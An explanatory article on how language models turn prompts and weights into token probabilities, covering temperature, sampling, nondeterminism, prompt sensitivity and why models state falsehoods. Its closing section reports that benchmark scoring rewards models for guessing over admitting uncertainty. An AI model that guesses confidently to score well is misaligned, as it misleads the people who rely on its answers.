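# Language-model outputs as probabilistic functions of prompt and weights, and the limits of describing them in human terms

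## What does a language model compute when it answers?

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and returns, for every item in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that the item comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. They produce an answer one item at a time. Software uses these probabilities to pick an item, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

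*Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), traces the idea of predicting upcoming words to the late 1940s, when Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and the psychologists George Miller and Jennifer Selfridge made it a formal problem. Fred Jelinek's speech-recognition group at IBM coined the term "language model" some decades later. The transformer, the network design that nearly all current models use, dates from 2017 and was intended for machine translation.

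People say that a language model "thinks", "knows" or "hallucinates" because its output reads like human writing. Many researchers object that these words mislead. They prefer to describe the output as a probabilistic function of the input text and the model's weights, which are numbers fixed by training.

### Tokens, weights and prompt

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or a symbol. Common English words are mostly one token each, while words in other languages tend to be split into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein. A model's vocabulary usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

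A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into probabilities. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Training sets the weights, and afterward they stay the same from one question to the next.

The prompt is everything in the model's input when it produces a token. In everyday use the word covers only what the user typed, but the input normally also contains instructions the user never sees, earlier turns of the conversation, any documents the software has fetched, and any part of the answer the model has already produced.

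The computation itself fits on one line:

P(next token | preceding tokens; weights)

The vertical bar means "given". The preceding tokens are the prompt, and the semicolon sets off the weights, which are the same for every prompt. The formula gives each token in the vocabulary a probability, and these probabilities add up to one. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) illustrates the formula with the words "To be or not to", after which a model might give its highest probability to "be".

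### From scores to probabilities

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, explains the arithmetic a model performs on a prompt. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through many layers, and in each layer an operation called attention mixes information from earlier positions into later ones. In the tutorial's example, the prompt is "refund order please", and one attention step builds a new vector for "please" from a weighted average, with about 31 per cent of the weight on "refund", 44 per cent on "order" and 25 per cent on "please" itself. By the last layer, the vector at the final position can reflect the whole prompt.

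The model then computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. It multiplies this final vector entry by entry with the token's stored vector, adds up the products, and adds a constant specific to that token. The stored vectors are part of the model's fixed weights, but the final vector depends on the prompt, so "Armstrong" can score high after "Neil" and low after "Twinkle twinkle".

Scores can be negative, and they do not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax makes probabilities of them. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Most systems also divide every score beforehand by a number T, the temperature:

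probability of token i = exp(scoreᵢ / T) ÷ [exp(score₁ / T) + exp(score₂ / T) + …]

Suppose a model is given the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was", taken from *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022), and scores only three tokens: "Neil" at 4, "Buzz" at 2 and "Yuri" at 1. These candidates and scores are invented, and a real model would score its entire vocabulary. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the scores are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which total 64.7. Dividing 54.6 by the total gives "Neil" a probability of about 0.84.

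| Candidate token (toy example) | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil | 4 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Buzz | 2 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Yuri | 1 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

At a given temperature, the probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. "Neil" leads "Buzz" by two points, which at temperature 1 makes it e² times as likely, or about 7.4 times. At temperature 0.5 the gap doubles and the ratio rises to about 55, while at temperature 2 the gap halves and the ratio falls to about 2.7. Temperature never changes the ranking of the candidates. Near zero, the top token gets practically all the probability, and at very high temperatures the shares become almost equal. The term comes from physics, and Jurafsky and Martin explain that a hot system moves through many states while a cold one stays in a few. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language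 Models* (2026) traces the technique to a 1985 paper by Ackley and colleagues.

The 0.84 is the probability that "Neil" is the next token after these particular words, not the probability that Armstrong was the first person on the Moon. Nothing in the formula refers to the Moon. Shanahan gives two other examples: a model will continue "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", and it will complete a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned after the destruction of the ring with "the Shire". A reader sees a historical fact, a line from a nursery rhyme and an event in a novel, but in each case the computation involves only a sequence of tokens and its likely continuation.

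### One token at a time

To produce an answer, the software has to choose tokens using these probabilities. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. This tends to produce dull and repetitive text, and developers of chat systems mostly prefer sampling, in which the software draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. Hydari and Iqbal describe the draw as a lookup. In the toy example at temperature 1, "Neil" covers the range from 0 to 0.84, "Buzz" from 0.84 to 0.96, and "Yuri" from 0.96 to 1. The software generates a random number between 0 and 1 and takes the token whose range contains it, so 0.50 gives "Neil" and 0.90 gives "Buzz".

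The software then appends the chosen token to the prompt, the model computes a new list of probabilities for the longer prompt, and the software draws again. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response. If the first draw chose "Neil", nearly all the probability in the next list will be on "Armstrong". If an unlucky draw chose "Buzz", nearly all of it will be on "Aldrin", because the model treats the drawn token like any other part of the prompt. The ordinary loop never deletes tokens, so a later passage can correct an earlier one only by adding more.

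Pure sampling can spoil a sentence because the vocabulary contains thousands of very unlikely tokens, and their combined probability is high enough that one is drawn fairly often. Lowering the temperature reduces this problem, as does discarding the least likely tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total. These settings belong to the software around the model and don't change its weights. Because tokens are still drawn at random, two runs on the same prompt can diverge at a single draw.

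The probability of a whole answer follows from the probabilities of its tokens by the product rule, also known as the chain rule, which *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* gives in this form:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₘ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₘ | t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

When the model answers a prompt, every factor is also conditioned on that prompt. Suppose that in the toy example "Armstrong" has a probability of 0.9 after "Neil", and "Aldrin" has the same probability after "Buzz". The answer "Neil Armstrong" then has a probability of 0.84 × 0.9, or about 0.76, and "Buzz Aldrin" has a probability of about 0.10. The model makes one answer more likely than another only through its next-token probabilities, one step at a time. It never lists complete answers and compares them, and there are too many for it to do so. With 50,000 tokens to choose from at each step, Hydari and Iqbal estimate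 that there are around 10⁹⁴ possible continuations of twenty tokens.

### What training does to the weights

Everything in the toy example hangs on the scores, and the scores come from the weights. Developers set these in two phases.

In pre-training, the model computes a probability list at every position in an enormous body of text. At each position, the training software calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The toy model's penalty would be 0.17 if the next token were "Neil" and 3.17 if it were "Yuri". Gradient descent then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty. After enough sentences about the Moon landing have shifted the weights, "Neil" scores high, without anyone having entered a fact about Armstrong.

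This phase produces a base model, which continues text plausibly and does little else. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work on GPT, OpenAI's series of models. Given a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable continuation, since lists of exercises look like that, but it is useless as an answer.

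Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on instructions paired with good responses. Developers also show it pairs of responses and raise the probability of the one that a human or another model preferred. More recently, they have added rewards for solutions that a program can check, such as those in mathematics. All of this changes the same weights that pre-training set. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against the common picture of post-training as a removable filter over a neutral core, using the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as a test case. In the official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers on politically sensitive subjects, and one could simply switch these filters off. But the model also refuses without them, and outside groups who wanted fewer refusals had to retrain it or edit its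 weights.

After post-training, a language model still assigns a probability to each possible next token, but those probabilities are less closely tied to human text. If a model has been rewarded for thousands of correct proofs, for example, its probabilities no longer estimate how a text on the web would continue. Millière and Buckner accordingly treat post-training as optimisation for functions beyond next-token prediction. Shanahan thinks post-training changes the basic account very little, because the result is still a model of how human text continues, slightly skewed towards what raters approve of. That was a fair description in early 2023, when post-training relied mostly on human ratings, but it fits less well now.

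When a model answers, its training text affects the output only through the weights, which Lin describes as a lossy and biased compression of that text. Models do reproduce some passages word for word, especially famous or formulaic ones, but they compute them again token by token without consulting a stored copy. The exception is retrieval, in which software searches a database or the web and pastes what it finds into the prompt. Lin reports that retrieval improved GPT-4's accuracy by 32.6 to 49.0 per cent on FreshQA, a test of questions about current facts. The weights were the same with and without retrieval, so the gain came from the prompt.

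Information that a user mentions in a conversation becomes part of the prompt and influences every token after it, but it does not change the weights. It does not affect later conversations unless the product saves it and puts it into a later prompt.

### The bare model and the system around it

People often use "language model" for both ChatGPT and the function inside it. Shanahan (2024) distinguishes between them in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*. The bare model maps a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution, and does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system. A simple chatbot adds two loops. The inner loop samples tokens until a reply is complete, and the outer loop alternates between the user's messages and the replies. The whole assistant system consists of the model, the loops, hidden instructions, sampling settings, and any tools and memory.

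Much of what seems like conversation depends on how this system arranges the text. Dialogue in a play script is a more common pattern in print than a question followed directly by its answer. Shanahan therefore imagines a system that adds a hidden preamble before the user's words. The preamble introduces a conversation between a human user and a clever, knowledgeable AI agent called BOT, and gives two sample exchanges, one about the sum of 2 and 2 and one about Einstein's birthplace. The system then adds the real question and, on a new line, the name BOT with a colon, so that the most likely continuation is an answer.

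Current products work on the same principle, except that post-training has prepared the model for the format. Suppose a user types "Who was the first person to walk on the Moon?" The model's input begins with a marker for system instructions, followed by the instructions, which in Jurafsky and Martin's minimal example call for a helpful and knowledgeable assistant that answers concisely and correctly. Next come a marker for the user's turn, the question, and typically a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model computes its first list of probabilities from this whole input, and the turn it then writes belongs to a character, the Assistant. Real instructions are much longer than the textbook's, and those for Anthropic's Claude run to thousands of tokens.

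OpenAI's software package Harmony performs this assembly for its gpt-oss models. The sample code combines a developer's instruction to talk like a pirate and a user's greeting into a single list of tokens for the model to complete. For agents, systems that act as well as write, the input grows as they work. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how a coding agent adds the user's request to a larger set of instructions and then queries the model. If the output contains a command in an agreed format, the software runs it and adds the result to the prompt for the next round.

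Claims about what "the model" can do are therefore often claims about a system that includes the model. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connects a language model to public genomics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. This comparison is looser than the one with FreshQA because it involves several models, but it supports the same conclusion.

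### One thesis, two claims

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits or mental states to something that is not human. The attribution may well be correct, as when someone says that a dog is afraid. Jurafsky and Martin list human words commonly used for language models, including "learn", "forget", "guess", "think", "deceive", "predict", "train" and "prompt". They keep "learn" and "forget" as convenient shorthand but object to "understand" and "intend", which they think imply something incorrect about the kind of agency a model has. The probabilistic description also uses human terms, since it relies on "predict", "train" and "prompt".

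The view that a model's output is a probabilistic function of prompt and weights, and that human terms for it mislead, combines two claims. The first is that the weights and the prompt determine a probability distribution for each token in an answer, and that the token is either drawn from this distribution or chosen as its top candidate. This closely describes how the models in question are built, and hardly anyone disputes it. How much it allows a person to predict is still an open question, which experiments can examine by changing the prompt, the weights or the sampling settings one at a time.

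The other claim is that "thinks", "knows" and "hallucinates" describe models inaccurately or give people false expectations. Softmax arithmetic alone cannot show whether this is true, because the answer depends on what something must be like for these words to apply to it, what trained models can do, and how readers and users understand the words.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that because developers pre-train models to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all that models do, and so they cannot reason. They object that this argument leaves out post-training and that it mistakes the training objective for a complete description of what the system does. The second error seems more serious, because it would remain even for a base model, which has had no post-training. A training objective specifies which outputs receive a low penalty, but not what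 has to happen inside the network to produce them.

Shanahan appears to take this step in the 2022 paper, writing that a bare model does not "really" know anything "because all it does, at a fundamental level ...". Readers took this as a reductionist manifesto. In the 2024 note, Shanahan rejected that reading and wished the wording had been more careful, for example that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction rather than "reduced to" it. Shanahan explained that the case against speaking of belief had always concerned the proper use of the word, which ordinarily applies to creatures that find things out by going and looking. That argument about vocabulary needs premises about belief that the mechanism does not supply.

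## How far do the prompt and the weights settle what a model says?

The prompt and the weights determine how likely each token is, and a random draw then picks one. In the toy example about the Moon landing, the answer "Neil Armstrong" had a probability of about 0.76, so roughly one run in four would produce something else. Lin uses this point to argue against the common complaint that language models can only produce the average of the internet. The bland, careful voice of many assistants comes from defaults such as low temperature and long, cautious hidden instructions, and developers could choose other defaults.

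The random draw is itself a computation. Software draws with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Hydari and Iqbal therefore state the claim in two versions, which in simplified notation are:

answer ~ D[P(· | prompt; weights)]

answer = D[P(· | prompt; weights), R]

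P stands for the model's probabilities, D for the decoding procedure with its temperature and other settings, and R for the current state of the random number generator. The sign ~ means "is a random sample from". Only one answer is possible once R is fixed as well, but someone who doesn't know R can only say how likely each answer is.

Hydari and Iqbal show this one token at a time. If two copies of a model start with the same prompt and the same generator state, they compute the same probabilities, draw the same random number, and pick the same token. Each copy adds that token to its prompt, and the same reasoning applies to the next token. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a working version in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a seed with each request, and the same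 input and seed produce the same text even at temperatures above zero.

All this assumes that both copies do their arithmetic in exactly the same way. On a busy server they often don't.

### Why answers differ at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. The same prompt should then produce the same text every time, but in practice it often doesn't.

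The trouble starts with rounding, because computers store the numbers in a neural network with a limited number of digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example with three significant digits, in which 1,230 plus 23.4 equals 1,250. Because each addition can round, the order of the additions can change the total. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When the company added the same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders, it got 102 different totals.

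Researchers disagree about why the order of calculations varies. Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, attribute it to parallel hardware, which runs thousands of calculations at once that may finish in any order. Thinking Machines Lab thinks this is mostly wrong. It repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result each time. It adds that a language model's computation normally contains no step whose result depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

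The company blames batching instead. A server processes many users' requests together, and the routines that add long lists of numbers divide the work differently depending on the size of the batch. A request therefore goes through slightly different arithmetic on a busy server than on a quiet one. The server would return the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but a user can't control what other people send.

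To measure the effect, the company gave Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 runs agreed for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the company switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

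Both continuations are true, and the model must have given them almost equal probabilities, because rounding can only change the top token when two candidates are nearly tied. Once one token differs, the model generates the rest of the text from a different prompt. The eight "New York City" runs can account for at most eight of the 80 texts, so the other 992 runs must have diverged from one another many times later.

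Making a model give identical answers every time slows it down. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds with the order-preserving routines and 26 without them. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to about 34 per cent. In its tests, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in the normal mode and one in the deterministic mode. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that if one user's request requires determinism, every request in the same batch has to use the slower routines, which reduced the server's throughput by 56 per cent in its measurements. These slowdowns may be why operators use deterministic modes mostly for debugging and verification.

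Rounding also matters above temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that it shifts the probabilities before any token is chosen. The prompt and the weights therefore fix the distribution only up to small numerical differences.

### How much counts as the prompt

When a user asks an assistant the same question on two different days, the model probably receives a different prompt each time. The product may have since saved new memories about the user, received new hidden instructions or found different web pages. Hydari and Iqbal distinguish this from randomness in sampling because the model's input has changed.

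Lin finds that publishers confuse models with systems in their rules on AI. SAGE, an academic publisher, warns authors that some models may have incomplete knowledge because their training data stops at a particular year. Lin objects that the year alone doesn't determine what a system can report, because many systems also retrieve current documents.

In an agent, the software adds the result of each action to the prompt, so part of the prompt comes from the agent's surroundings. That result depends on the action and on the state of the world at that moment, such as the contents of a database. In Hydari and Iqbal's example of a customer-service agent, the model's text may cause the software to look up an order or pass the case to a human. If sampling changes a few tokens at that point, the agent gets different information back, and everything it writes afterwards follows from a different prompt.

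Fixing the random seed doesn't make an agent's run repeatable, because the web pages and databases it reads can still change. To repeat a run, engineers have to record the full prompt and every tool result, and play them back. A file the agent opened or an email from a stranger may be the real explanation for an action that someone attributes to the prompt.

Small numerical differences also have larger effects in agents. An agent sends its whole transcript back to the model at every step, so most servers save time by caching intermediate results for text they have already processed. Reusing those results can change the order in which numbers are added. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this on 80 tool-using tasks at temperature zero, sending one request at a time to rule out effects of batching. Without the cache, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability.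 Runs with the cache differed from runs without it in 37.4 per cent of tasks for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. With the weights compressed to about four bits each, as is common for models on personal computers, the figure was 82.5 per cent.

When the experimenters restored the cache to the same state, each kind of run gave exactly the same output again. The server was deterministic, but its output depended on what earlier requests had left in the cache, which is part of neither the prompt nor the weights. In a separate test with school mathematics problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, but overall accuracy did not detectably change.

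### How much the wording matters

Experimenters can also keep a question the same and change only its presentation. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied formatting, such as spacing, capitalisation and separators, in prompts that contained a few solved examples followed by a new question. The accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats that meant the same thing. The effect persisted with larger models, more examples and training on instructions. How well a format worked with one model was also a poor predictor of how well it worked with another, so comparing models on a single format could easily mislead.

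Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this came from the scoring. Benchmark software often scores a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the options and counting the highest as its answer, without checking what the model writes. If one wording of the prompt leads the model to begin with "The correct option is", the probability of "B" as the first token shows little about which option the model would go on to name. Other software checks the written answer but accepts only certain formats, so it marks a correct answer wrong if the phrasing is unexpected.

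One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve versions of the instructions for each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the usual scoring gave Google's Gemma-2 accuracies from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the version. Random guessing would get 0.25 with four options. When another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read each full answer and compared it with the correct one, Gemma-2's average accuracy was about 0.90, and the standard deviation across the twelve versions fell from 0.28 to 0.005.

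The table gives their results for all six benchmarks. "Ranking agreement" is the average correlation between the models' rankings under different versions of the instructions, where 1 means the order never changes. The last column comes from human annotators, who marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Ranking agreement, usual scoring | Ranking agreement, model as judge | Questions with the same mark under all 12 versions |
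|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | not available | 0.81 | 88% |

Hua and colleagues conclude that the scoring accounts for much of the reported sensitivity, and that the models are steadier than researchers had thought. The evidence for this is good for average scores and rankings, except perhaps on GPQA, where agreement reached only 0.50, but it is weaker for individual questions. Across all six benchmarks, 73 per cent of questions got the same mark under every wording, and the rest were marked right under some wordings and wrong under others. Average scores can stay the same while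 many answers change, if the gains and losses cancel out. On MATH, the ranking of models hardly moved, although the marks changed on about a third of the questions.

Some of these changes may have nothing to do with wording. Hua and colleagues always took the most probable token to make outputs deterministic, but the Feynman experiment shows that this isn't enough on a shared server. For three of the benchmarks, the annotators marked answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which runs on such servers. Separating the effect of wording from that of the server would require running each version several times.

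The judge is also a language model with a prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that anyone who replaces the old scoring with a model should measure how much the judge's verdicts depend on its instructions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tried two equivalent instructions, one beginning "You are an impartial judge" and the other asking the judge to act as a fair and unbiased evaluator. Switching between them changed how often the verdicts flipped between repeated trials and reversed the majority verdict on several questions, though the test had only ten questions. Hua and colleagues' judge was also given the correct answer, and its marks closely matched those of the human annotators, so their main result probably holds.

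The 76-point figure from 2023 is therefore a poor guide to how much wording matters to someone reading the answers. But the newer results come from models released no later than early 2025, and even in those results, wording could easily decide the answer to a difficult question. Whether such brittleness means a model lacks understanding is a separate question.

### How training text shows in the answers

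Training text influences an answer through the weights. One way to detect this is to set a task in which the frequency of words and sentences should make no difference. In 2023, McCoy and colleagues did this in *Embers of Autoregression* with a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message is, but OpenAI's GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely piece of English and only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one.

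McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | coded message) ∝ P(coded message | answer) × P(answer)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common such an answer is in general. For a perfect decoder, only the correct answer fits, so its frequency doesn't matter. For an imperfect decoder, several answers fit to some degree. Suppose the first factor is 0.6 for the correct sentence and 0.4 for a wrong one, but the wrong one is 100 times as common in ordinary text. The products are then in the ratio 0.6 to 40, so the wrong sentence is about 67 times as probable. These invented numbers show how a model can follow the cipher fairly well and still print something more ordinary than the message.

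The same group repeated the tests in 2024 on o1, an OpenAI model trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of familiar tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it still did better, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the answer was likely text. Training for reasoning had reduced the effect but not removed it. An assistant system with a code tool could also run a short decoding program, which would work equally well on common and rare messages.

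A more probable answer is not necessarily more likely to be correct. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) compares several ways of choosing tokens, including beam search, which keeps several partial answers at once and extends those with the highest total probability. In its tests of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with written-out reasoning, beam search often got the worst results. The comparison is rough, because many runs reached the length limit before giving an answer. Still, it is a reason to distinguish how common the correct answer is, which McCoy and colleagues varied, from the probability the model assigns to an answer. Beam search looks for the answer with the highest such probability, whether or not it is correct.

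Some researchers try to trace a model's answer back to specific training documents. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the institute's OLMo models, whose training text is public. It finds stretches of the answer that also occur word for word in the training text. The search takes only seconds because the trillions of training tokens are indexed. The tool keeps the longest and most distinctive matches and shows the user documents that contain them. For example, if an OLMo model wrote that Feynman was "born on May 11, 1918", a user might find a biography with that exact phrase.

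A match proves that the phrase was in the training text, but not that the document caused the answer, and the tool's developers warn against reading it that way. Hundreds of other pages may give the same date, and the model might have produced the sentence without any one of them. A missing match also proves little, since a model can combine facts from several documents or reword them. Outsiders cannot use the method on most commercial models because the companies that make them keep the training text private.

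Influence functions address the causal question more directly by estimating how much the probability of an answer would change if a given passage had counted slightly more in training. The calculation compares the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the answer more likely with the direction in which the passage pushed them. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. In small models, the most influential passages often shared words with the answer, while in larger ones they were more often related by theme. These estimates are approximate, and they describe the effect of a small change in how much a passage counts, not of removing it completely. The direct test would be to train the model again without the passage, which for a large model takes far too much computation to do routinely.

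Training is also a computation, and developers can repeat it exactly if they control enough details. LMSYS reports that two separate runs of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that uses rewards, produced identical training curves on Qwen3-8B. In a setup like that, the training data, code and seeds determine the weights, much as the prompt, weights and a seed determine an answer.

### What "determined by" does not imply

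Something can be fully determined and still be impossible to predict in practice. A random number generator's seed determines every number it will produce, yet engineers design the generator so that the numbers look random. In the Feynman experiment, nobody could have told from the prompt that the texts would first differ at token 103. The experimenters learned this by running the model. Millière and Buckner similarly argue that researchers cannot reliably predict all of a model's capabilities before training, even though they can often trace them to the data afterwards. A model's plausible chess moves are less surprising once one knows that its training text contained thousands of recorded games.

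Karelin and colleagues attach much more importance to unpredictability. They argue that if everything is determined in advance, meaning can make no difference to what a system does, and that irregularities in the arithmetic may bring language models closer to genuine understanding. They also propose a test: if randomness can be removed without affecting the system's behaviour, it played no constructive part. The evidence suggests that the variation caused by rounding fails this test. Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation and lost only speed, and in *Same Request, Different Answer* the repeatable runs solved the mathematics problems about as accurately as the others.

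A complex process can also produce a determined output. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in a giant table of possible exchanges. Its output depends entirely on its input and stored data. So does a language model's, but a language model does not work from such a table. Millière and Buckner point out that models produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, and that their capacity to memorise is limited. Describing output as a function of input and stored numbers fits both machines but does not explain how they differ.

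Like a language model's output, any computer program's output is a function of its input and stored values, sometimes with a random draw added. A payroll program's output depends on the hours worked and the stored tax rates. A chess program's move depends on the position and the numbers it uses to evaluate positions, and a program that deals cards adds a random draw. This doesn't imply that the chess program plays badly or that the payroll program can't add. These programs differ in which function they compute. Finding out which function a language model computes requires experiments on its outputs or an examination of what happens inside the network.

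## Why do models state falsehoods so fluently?

The function a model computes produces false statements as fluently as true ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. Such errors are commonly called hallucinations. Many researchers dispute the term, but the paper's explanation doesn't depend on it.

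Three different wrong dates for a person's birthday suggest that the model had spread its probability over many dates, so that nearly any draw would be wrong. A single wrong date might just be an unlucky draw. The wording around a date is much easier to get right, because training text repeatedly shows how to spell English words and phrase an answer, and these patterns carry over to new sentences. No pattern links a person's name to a birthday. A model can therefore learn to write fluent sentences about birthdays from text that never mentions the birthday in question.

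### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues formalize this by comparing the task of generating valid statements with the task of sorting given statements into valid and invalid ones. They prove that a well-calibrated model that rarely generates errors could also sort with few mistakes. A well-calibrated model must therefore generate errors where sorting is hard.

Half the statements in the sorting test come from the training text, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors, and half are picked at random from the E plausible false statements. Any language model can be used to sort them, because it gives every statement a probability. The rule labels a statement valid if its probability is above 1/E, and invalid otherwise.

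Suppose this rule wrongly accepts a tenth of the false statements. The model gives each of them a probability above 1/E, so together they make up more than a tenth of what it generates. Now suppose that the rule also wrongly rejects a tenth of the training text. If the model matches the training text in how much probability lies below the threshold, about a tenth of its own output lies there too. Valid statements can fill little of that space, since they are few and each has a probability of at most 1/E, and the rest must be false. The rule is wrong about 10 per cent of the test, but the two kinds of mistake add up to an error rate of about 20 per cent in the generated text. In general:

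error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting mistakes) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. When the model answers prompts, V is instead the largest number of valid answers to any one question, and E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is only about 0.005.

The last term, δ, is the difference between the model and the training text in the share of probability that falls above the threshold. A small δ is a weak form of calibration. When a forecaster is calibrated, events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training keeps δ small. If a model gave too much probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling all their probabilities down slightly would lower the average penalty, and gradient descent should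 make such a simple correction. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 fit this argument, since the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and reinforcement learning made it less so.

Some of the assumptions are unrealistic, since real training text contains falsehoods and users ask questions unlike those in it. Kalai and colleagues expect both differences to raise the error rate, so the lower bound would still hold. The assumption about δ matters more, because a model that violates it can have an error rate below the bound. For example, a program that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is useless as a model of text.

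The proof would apply equally to a system that produced whole paragraphs at once, if developers had trained it to match the frequencies of text. It does not depend on tokens, transformers or writing from left to right. This is a reason to doubt the common explanation that models make things up because they are "only autocomplete".

### Facts seen once

The bound is most informative about facts that follow no pattern. Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier theorem about such facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but it did not allow for prompts or for "I don't know" as an answer. The 2025 paper adds both. It shows that a base model's error rate on these facts should be at least about the share of them that occur exactly once in training. If 20 per cent of birthday facts occur once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

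A model could memorise the facts that appear only once in its training text, but the share of such facts helps estimate how many it never saw. The method goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. It uses the share of observations that have occurred only once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be new. For example, Einstein's birthday appears in many places, while another person's may appear only in a single obituary. If the text contains many birthdays that appear only in a single obituary, there must be many more people whose obituaries are missing from it.

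For some people, a model has learned what a sentence about their birthday looks like but not the date. Declining to answer would avoid an error, but text that mentions a birthday mostly gives the date, so a base model that reproduces the frequencies of its training text will give one too. A date picked uniformly at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

The 20 per cent figure omits two terms that the full theorem subtracts: δ, a small term for the number of wrong answers, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The second term is about 1.5 percentage points for a hundred million birthday examples, but almost 12 for one million, which lowers the guaranteed minimum from 20 per cent to about 8. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated method has an error rate barely above the share of facts seen once, so the bound is close to the best possible for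 this kind of fact.

Better models can eliminate other kinds of error. In ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", but the correct answer is 1. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Reasoning would not, however, recover a birthday that was missing from the training text.

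### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong, and to some extent it does, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. If a model's best answer has a 20 per cent chance of being right, giving it earns 0.2 points on average, compared with 0 for abstaining.

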